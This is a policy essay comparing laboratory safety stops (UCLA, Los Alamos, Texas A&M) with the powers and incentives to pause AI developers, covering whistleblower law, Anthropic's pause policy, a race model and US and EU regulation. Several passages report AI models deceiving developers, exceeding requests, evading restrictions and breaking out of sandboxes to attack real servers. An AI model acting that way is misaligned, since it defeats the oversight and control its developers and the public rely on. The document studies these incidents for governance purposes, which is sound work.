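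Surveys suggest that many researchers underestimate the danger. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reports that some 86% of about 2,400 scientists surveyed believed their laboratories were safe, yet just under half had been injured. The injuries included animal bites, so many were probably minor. Kansas State University describes a separate comparison in which researchers rated their personal risk much lower than their institution did.

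Ménard and Trant also report how researchers in different kinds of workplace described their own habits:

| | Universities | Industry | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | 18% | 43% | 36% |
| Consistently wear a lab coat | 66% | 87% | 73% |
| Consistently wear eye protection | 61% | 83% | 76% |

A chemical fire burns an industrial chemist as badly as an academic one, so personal exposure is a poor explanation for these gaps. Employers' rules and supervision are a more likely explanation, although the work also differs and people tend to exaggerate their good habits. This is fairly encouraging for AI, because a company can supervise its staff closely even when they are in no danger.

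### The professor and the university

In all three accidents, the person working at the bench was injured, while other people controlled much of the training, equipment and supervision. A university laboratory therefore resembles an AI company more than Manheim's remark suggests. Senior researchers also tend to see less danger. *Just how safe is working in a laboratory?*, by Evans, describes a survey in which 94% of senior researchers thought their laboratories had appropriate safety measures, compared with 69% of junior researchers.

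Harran told investigators that he had encouraged people to wear lab coats and knew of no university rule requiring them. UCLA's former chemical safety manager said that if professors did not enforce protective equipment, nobody did. At Texas Tech, safety inspectors could not close a laboratory. Some professors there saw reports of violations as "building a case" against them, and said they could not "babysit" their students.

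This can happen even when professors care about safety. Merlic and colleagues credited the Hawaii professor with a genuine interest in safety, partly because he had asked Ekins-Coward about it before hiring her. But they also described strong pressure to publish and win funding, and the National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014) also lists pressure to be productive among the influences on laboratory safety. The university's checks were weak. In their second report, Merlic and colleagues noted that an inspection in January 2016 had found only documentation problems, although the tank was already in the room.

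The financial penalties were small. California fined UCLA $31,875 over Sangji's death, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Felony charges filed against UC and a UCLA chemistry professor*. That is about 0.3% of $10 million, and US agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more when they assess new regulations. The University of Hawaii faced fines of $115,500, according to the blog Metroforensics (2016). The damage to its laboratory came to about $800,000, according to UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University of Hawai’i (UH)*.

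These figures leave out legal costs and embarrassment, which can be much larger. In 2011 prosecutors brought felony charges against Harran and the university's governing board. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the charges were thought to be the first in the United States over an accident in an academic laboratory. University officials called them outrageous and pointed out that an earlier state investigation had found no wilful violation. The board settled in 2012. Two years later Harran agreed to community service and a $10,000 payment, and was not convicted.

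Universities and funders can also give professors a larger stake in safety without putting them in danger. After its accident, Texas Tech moved its safety office under the vice president for research, who controls the university's internal research money. The Department of Homeland Security, which had funded the explosives work, began requiring a safety plan from the university research centres it supports. An AI developer could similarly have its safety staff report to whoever allocates computing power.

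Such changes seem to have spread slowly. More than ten years after Sangji died, Ménard and Trant found no evidence of a fundamental change in how academic chemists approach safety.

### What could replace personal exposure at an AI company

Liability is the most direct substitute, because it makes the company pay for harm to other people. Its main weakness is that a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the company, a worse one would not add to its loss. Owners of nuclear plants partly get around this by sharing liability for a large accident.

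The evidence from laboratories concerns much smaller sums. In early 2010, the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported* described $67,700 in fines for alleged violations at UCLA since Sangji's death, which the university disputed. If the state was right, one death and a modest fine had not been enough to fix the problem within about a year. We can't infer much from this about how an AI developer would respond to a bill for billions of dollars.

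Bad publicity can work faster, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

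A company's concern for its reputation protects the public only if the public finds out about accidents. UCLA had not told state regulators about the 2007 burn, and the organizations Anthropic contacted about its models' intrusions had not noticed them. A company that worries about its reputation has reason to be careful, but also to keep accidents quiet. Mandatory reporting would remove some of the temptation to hide them.

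Kokotajlo's decision is also evidence that conscience can outweigh a great deal of money. In the model, someone who cares about strangers counts part of the strangers' loss as their own. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI. But they were a small fraction of the companies' staff, and shares give employees a financial reason to want fast progress. Conscientious people may also leave, as Kokotajlo did, and they can't then object to a risky experiment from inside.

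Those who stay need to be able to speak without losing their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worry AI staff are not illegal. Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. In 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company was using such agreements to silence people, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*.

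It can be very hard to tell whether a company has retaliated against an employee. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such a case discourages other employees from speaking up because almost nobody can prove what happened. This seems plausible whether or not OpenAI retaliated.

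Several governments have tried to strengthen whistleblower protections. California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, covers employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. This gap is serious because an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice a problem. In September, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website, with the option to remain anonymous (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

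A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. According to AIWI, which campaigns for the bill, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an employee could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, and would need only a reasonable belief that there was a problem. If the company retaliated, the employee could get their job back and double their lost pay. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October.

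Such a law would make warnings safer to give, but someone still has to act on them. Ekins-Coward told her professor about the shocks and the gas igniting in the smaller vessel, and the experiment went ahead the next day.

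## What does a safety stop cost when rivals keep working?

National laboratories try to ensure that warnings like Ekins-Coward's are acted on by giving all workers stop-work authority, as Berkeley Lab does. Workers can use it partly because stopping costs them little. A technician who halts a job still gets paid. The government funds the work and reimburses the laboratory's reasonable costs during a delay, and no competitor takes its customers. But stopping for an afternoon costs little in most workplaces. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, is a harder test because it has had to stop for months and even years.

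### The 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos

On July 7, 2004, staff at Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. On July 16 the director suspended everything except critical work. (Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed.)

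According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, managers sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk and restarted the safest first. Nearly all of the 341 low-risk activities had resumed by mid-August, but most of the 18 riskiest resumed between October and February. Some explosive tests, which had continued under special supervision, did not return to normal until May 2005, ten months after the stop began. Staff found more than 3,400 safety and security problems and had to fix 430 of them before restarting.

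Nobody knows exactly what this cost, because for months the laboratory did not record the hours people spent on it. Los Alamos estimated $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that oversees weapons work, put the maximum at $370 million. Part of the gap comes from how they counted teams that had partly restarted. GAO gives the example of a team that has labour costs of $10,000 a day and spends a tenth of its time on hazardous work. If only that work were still suspended, Los Alamos would count $1,000 a day as lost and NNSA would count the full $10,000. The two estimates equal about 6% and 19% of the laboratory's annual operating costs, which were about $2 billion.

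The government paid nearly all of the stand-down's cost. NNSA at first questioned whether the director had the authority to order a stand-down, but decided that the contract allowed one for serious safety and security concerns. By late 2005 it was disputing only $14.3 million with the University of California, which ran the laboratory.

Managers told GAO that almost all programmes had recovered by the end of the 2005 fiscal year, and the weapons programme had changed only one major delivery date. It met the others partly by dropping less important tests and leaving scientists less time to analyse results. The stop also disrupted work at other sites. Sandia National Laboratories could not build 300 weapon components, worth $75,000 each, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part. The stop hardly affected chemical, environmental and energy research at Los Alamos, since few of those projects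 had critical deadlines.

The laboratory also exempted work that it could not afford to stop. For example, it went ahead with a shipment of test fuel to France because officials said that missing it would have caused a delay of several years and added $1 billion in costs. An AI developer that kept its most urgent project running through a safety pause would probably be accused of not pausing at all.

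The University of California had rivals of a sort. It had run Los Alamos since the 1940s, but in 2003 the government decided to open the contract to competition, and in June 2006 a consortium that included the university replaced it, according to a later GAO report. This competition may even have encouraged the stand-down, since a bidder with a poor safety record had good reason to show that it took safety seriously.

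### The plutonium pause that began in 2013

The second stop lasted much longer. On June 27, 2013, the laboratory's director, by then Charles McMillan, paused work at the only US facility that makes plutonium cores for nuclear weapons and cuts up old ones for testing. Davis and Verhaagen (2013), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013*, a memo for a federal safety board, attributed the decision to problems found in safety reviews. The main worry was criticality, an uncontrolled chain reaction that can start when too much plutonium comes together and can kill anyone nearby. The laboratory had only one qualified engineer, a junior one, left to prevent this.

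The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) reports that McMillan was reluctant to stop until Neile Miller, then acting head of NNSA, called to recommend it. McMillan told employees that the pause would last less than a year and would not significantly affect the laboratory's mission. Some work restarted within months, but the testing and production of cores stopped for about four years, and Los Alamos missed 29 planned tests.

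An internal estimate from 2013 put the lost productivity at more than $1 million a day. Over four years that would be about $1.5 billion, but the true figure is probably lower because other work in the building gradually resumed. Los Alamos had made no new cores for weapons since 2011, so the pause does not fully explain the shortage.

People disagreed about how much the pause harmed the mission. McMillan (2014) told the Senate that production of one refurbished warhead had stayed on schedule. Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary for most of the pause, called the interruption in testing "significant" but thought the existing cores would still work. Both can be right, because the country already had a large stockpile. Missing the tests made it less sure of its weapons but didn't reduce their number.

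About a year into the pause, an official told a trade publication, "We're not up against a calendar" (article archived by the watchdog group LASG). An AI executive would be unlikely to say that about a delayed model.

Without that pressure, the laboratory was slow to fix its problems. In 2017 it still had only 10 of the 27 criticality engineers it needed. Yet the companies running it had received $10.7 million of a possible $14.4 million in profit for 2016 in the category that includes this work, and the government reimbursed their expenses separately. If a stop costs the people in charge almost nothing, they have less reason to fix the problems quickly.

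### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training or delay release if it could build models faster than it could meet its own safety requirements. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment and ended the escalating AI Safety Levels. Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on what every developer does, and that if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

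The old promise always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version was much broader. If a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

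Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and promises more only in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
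| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" sets a high bar, requiring a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. The table also leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in such a race, although its argument is about that situation. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, according to its log of policy changes. It already had that freedom, which is a weaker assurance than a promise to delay.

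Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself to pause (Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Some of the company's staff had encouraged that impression. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling an earlier critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". It also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, saying that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger defends himself by saying that he was describing what the conditions were, and never said that they could not change.

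Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the promise, but he still considers the promise broken. He worries that pointing to a worse competitor could excuse almost any risk. The old exception at least applied only when Anthropic's own contribution would be small, but the company is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first.

Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss of the promise because they had never thought a pause likely. They also thought that keeping both the promise and its exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. But they think that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation.

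### When would a pause reduce the risk?

Anthropic's argument depends on a comparison. Let *a* be the amount by which a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe from the developer's own model. Let *q* be the chance that pausing would put a less careful rival in the lead, and *b* the risk that this would add. Pausing lowers the total risk only if

*a* > *q* × *b*

Suppose a model carries a 4% risk of catastrophe, and pausing for six months to add safeguards would cut this to 1%. The pause removes 3 percentage points of risk. If it also gives a careless rival a 50% chance of taking the lead, and this would add 4 points, the expected addition is 2 points. The pause therefore lowers the total risk by 1 point.

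Now suppose the model is less dangerous and the pause would cut its risk from 2% to 1%. The rival still adds 2 percentage points of risk on average, so the pause raises total risk by 1 point.

Nobody can measure these quantities for a real model, but the comparison shows a weakness in the argument that a developer should keep going because someone worse would take the lead. With the same rival, that argument gets weaker as the developer's own model becomes more dangerous.

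The company making the estimate also stands to profit from continuing. Its rivals can reason the same way, and each may believe that it is the careful one. Two companies in the position of the second example would both keep going. If they paused together for the same length of time, neither would gain on the other, and each would remove a point of risk.

A pause might also change what governments do. Williams and Freund argue that it would credibly show that a company took the danger seriously, and could prompt action on the wider problem. In the second example, a pause would be worthwhile if that action removed more than another point of risk. Anthropic can warn in its reports that the risk is too high, but a warning is less likely to prompt action if the company goes ahead anyway.

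### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects safety. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

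A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

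*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 and five teams, *s* is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams *s* is 1, and there is no disaster.

The paper's formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster, again with *μ* = 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
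| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information about the teams' abilities. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. But if teams know only their own ability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes the race safer because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win. When enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing everyone's ability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

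When everyone knows everything, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a leader with twice the lead can be twice as safe. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows much the same logic.

In this model a disaster is just as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, yet the teams still skimp on safety. Sharing the harm would therefore not be enough to make developers careful if they also feared losing the race.

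The model simplifies competition to a race with one winner, in which precautions only slow a team down, whereas a real company can lose customers by selling an unreliable product. The teams also cannot make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could reduce the danger. This omission matters for the finding about information. Knowing how close a rival is may tempt a leader to cut corners, but companies would need some of the same knowledge to check that everyone was keeping to a joint pause.

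### Stops that AI companies have made

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

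The cancellation is good evidence that some stops are possible despite competition, because OpenAI gave up a product it wanted to sell. But it had plenty of others. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI cancelled one release and went on developing models, so it gave up much less than it would have by stopping development for ten months.

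AI companies can also make smaller stops without falling far behind rivals. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, and OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model that kept getting around its restrictions. OpenAI could also have halted the test run its on-call staff examined on June 27, and rivals would have gained little. Stop-work authority over a single run or tool could therefore work in AI with few changes. The argument about rivals applies mainly to long pauses in building more capable models.

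In July, employees of several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the first count of signatures on July 28, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

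The letter's signatories ask for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. They also accept Anthropic's premise that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Signing a letter is far easier than shelving a model, so it is weaker evidence of what these people would do under pressure.

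Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*. Amodei still opposes a general pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A company that waits loses less ground if its competitors have to wait too.

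### Laboratories race too

Laboratories also face competition. Los Alamos began as part of a race to build the atomic bomb. Decades later, a review of its plutonium facility blamed weaknesses in its safety culture on a focus on production deadlines, which workers said were usually tied to bonuses. A 2013 study found that the facility's gloveboxes leaked nearly three times a month, sometimes because people were rushing. University scientists compete for publications and funding.

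Flu researchers paused their work for about a year even though others could have overtaken them. Researchers who come second lose much of the credit for a discovery, but they usually keep their jobs and can publish something related.

An AI company has more to lose from a safety stop than Los Alamos did, and can lose it faster. Open-weight models are only months behind, so if a leading developer stopped for ten months, as parts of Los Alamos did, anyone might be able to download a model as capable as its own. Many of its customers could switch to a competitor within days. By contrast, four years after the plutonium pause began, the government was still studying whether to move the work to another site.

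A company's investors also bear the cost of a stop, and no government reimburses them. A rich company with several products can absorb a cancelled release, as OpenAI did, but a smaller one that depends on its next model for revenue or investment might not survive a long delay.

Weapons laboratories have stopped some of their most important experiments while their rivals were still a threat. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests, and the pause lasted almost three years until the Soviet Union resumed testing. Each country had some chance of catching the others cheating, because large explosions shake the ground and can scatter fallout. AI companies would find it harder to check on one another, because a data centre training a new model can look much the same from outside as one serving customers.

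## Who can order an AI developer to stop?

The 2013 plutonium pause at Los Alamos came only after a call from the National Nuclear Security Administration. The call presumably worked because the agency owned the building, paid for the work inside it and set the profit of the companies running the laboratory. Nobody has all of that power over an AI developer. Boards, investors, suppliers, customers and governments each have some of it, but most of governments' formal power applies to what a company sells rather than what it builds.

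### The Department of Energy as owner

The department owns most of its laboratories' sites and reimburses the contractors that run them, so it can end an activity by no longer paying for it. It also pays them a fee, which it can reduce after a serious safety failure, and it can give the contract to someone else. In 1988 Congress added the power to fine contractors that break nuclear safety rules, and later extended it to ordinary workplace safety. Several universities and other nonprofits were exempt from paying these fines until Congress changed the law in 2005. A nonprofit's fines still cannot exceed the fees it receives in a year.

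On February 14, 2014, a drum of radioactive waste burst in the Department of Energy's underground disposal site in New Mexico. Workers at Los Alamos had packed it with a wheat-based cat litter, which reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. About 20 people received small doses of radiation, and the site stopped burying waste for almost three years. The department cut the Los Alamos contractor's fee for that year by about $57 million, or 90%. It later put the contract out to bid, and a new consortium took over in 2018.

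Replacing a contractor has a limited effect because most of the staff stay. At Los Alamos, the University of California belonged to both the old consortium and the new one. But the Department of Energy could penalize the contractor for how the laboratory did its work, even if the laboratory had not sold anything.

### Grants and permits at universities

The government pays for much of the research in university laboratories, though it does not own them. The National Institutes of Health can suspend or end a grant if an institution breaks its biosafety rules. An institution that takes the agency's money for genetic engineering must follow the rules in all such work, including projects that others fund.

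This control over funding is strong enough to be misused. In 2025 the government froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard over a dispute unrelated to laboratory safety, and a federal judge later ruled the freeze unlawful.

A laboratory that takes no federal money can ignore threats to cut federal funding, but it still needs permission to keep the most dangerous pathogens. Anyone in the United States who wants to hold anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or several dozen other listed agents must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture. Officials inspect the laboratory and can suspend its registration.

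In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne bacteria. The university did not report the infection, as the law required, and a watchdog group uncovered it the next year through a public records request. In June 2007 the CDC ordered the university to stop all its work with listed agents. The university agreed to pay $1 million in February 2008.

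The fine was small for a large university, but the suspension stopped the research. A similar rule for AI would require a permit to hold a model with certain abilities, whether or not the company planned to sell it. It would also need a list of models, like the list of pathogens, and regulators would have as much trouble as Anthropic did deciding which models belong on it.

### When the overseer wants the results

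An owner can be a poor overseer if it badly wants what the laboratory produces. The Department of Energy is responsible for maintaining the country's nuclear weapons, and critics have long accused it of putting production ahead of safety.

The most embarrassing case for the department was Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium cores. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it to investigate environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell International, later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. The department owned the plant and had its own staff there, yet other parts of the government had to bring the contractor to court.

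In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the Department of Energy's weapons sites from outside the department, but the board can only make recommendations. Twenty years later, GAO found that the department's own safety office still lacked some of the independence and authority it needed. Congress had gone further with civilian nuclear power in 1974, when it took safety regulation away from the agency that also promoted the industry and gave it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

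The plutonium pause at Los Alamos showed the same weakness in a milder form, because the department kept paying the contractor most of its available profit during the slow repairs. Whoever oversees an AI developer therefore needs some independence from the product as well as power over the company.

### Boards, investors, suppliers and customers

A board of directors has the clearest legal authority, since it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

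A narrower use of the board's authority has worked better. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models too. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, welcomed this but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. It also saw signs that the nonprofit above the company may not be overseeing it independently.

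Investors can refuse to provide more money, but they usually bought their shares because they expected fast growth. Cloud suppliers could act much faster, because most developers rent at least some of the computers their models need to run. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, because of violent posts, and the site was offline for about a month. However, Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so each would damage its own investment by cutting off the developer it backs. Google also develops AI itself and has its own data centres, and it is unlikely to cut off its own work.

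Large customers can switch to another developer, but they seldom see what happens during training, and they may want weaker limits. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop restrictions on military uses of its models, and threatened to stop doing business with the company when it refused. This is the Rocky Flats problem again, because the government would have to oversee the companies whose models it wants to use.

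### What Europe can order

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest formal powers now in force. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require companies to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be liable simply for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation. Before August the Commission had to rely on persuasion, and it spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

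It is unclear how well the office can use these powers. Before they took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people and that the Commission can interview a company's employees during an investigation. Enforcement could also have political consequences, because President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law.

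The powers to restrict, withdraw and recall all concern the European market, so a company could comply by closing its European service and go on training the next model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also pointed out in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that a developer can say it has shut down the model in question and moved on to another.

### The dispute over research

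The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. On a plain reading, this exempts much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026. But the European Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage serious risks from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among those risks, so the disagreement is about when the duties apply.

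Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the Act is product legislation, designed around the moment when a company places something on the market. An agent that breaks out of a test may do damage without ever having been placed on the market.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's agents attacked real servers, but OpenAI had intended them to stay in a sandbox. A company could therefore argue that such an escape was an accident in exempt research.

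The Commission's case looks stronger for models already on sale, because the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. It looks weaker for the unreleased OpenAI model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission could still argue that OpenAI's risk assessments for its other models should have covered its testing methods. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the inquiry made a similar point to Bloomberg, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

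It is also unclear how far the Act covers internal use. According to the Act's preamble, the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for its own processes, provided that the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a developer's products might well be essential, but nobody has tested this in court.

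The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drawing on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The requests covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. As of December 6, 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January.

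In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, Brussels says OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required. If Brussels is right, the exemption does not remove every duty during testing.

Pandit suggested that regulators could spell out what they may require after an incident, such as keeping models off the internet until the company fixes the problem. This would resemble the limits on BELLA's physicists much more than a recall would, because it would change the experiment and not just the sale of the result.

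### American laws and an unofficial veto

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a company's internal use of its models more clearly than the European law does. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's controls. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks.

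However, the state cannot order a company to stop. The attorney general can only seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It must report a model that deceives it to get around controls only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this law.

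New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version legislators first passed also barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the closest the act came to a power to stop a developer, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

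*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that three states have laws requiring safety frameworks but objects that none of these laws guarantees that a framework is adequate. Congress could also override the state laws. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft that would temporarily pre-empt some state AI laws.

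President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, about models with advanced hacking abilities. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order told officials to design a voluntary way for developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

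| | Status | Does it reach research and internal use? | Can anyone order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Disputed before release; partly exempt for internal use | Yes, on the European market |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, through duties to assess and report | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes, much as in California | No |
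| US executive order | Signed June 2, 2026 | Offers access before release, but sets no rules for training or internal use | No |

In practice, the administration has done more than the order suggests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that it intervened twice in summer 2026 to restrict or delay access to models, first to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. ARI describes the government as regularly preventing releases based on criteria it has not specified.

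So an American developer can face something like a veto even though no law provides for one. A company that hopes for government contracts has good reason to go along with an informal request. Such requests may be useful in an emergency, but they are a poor substitute for Berkeley Lab's procedures, under which physicists know in advance what the limits are and what they must do to change them. An administration could also stop making these requests at any time, or use them to punish a company it dislikes.

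The latest federal initiative leaves most of the work to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29. Part of the accord is summarized as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

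### The testing exception in the AI Kill Switch Act

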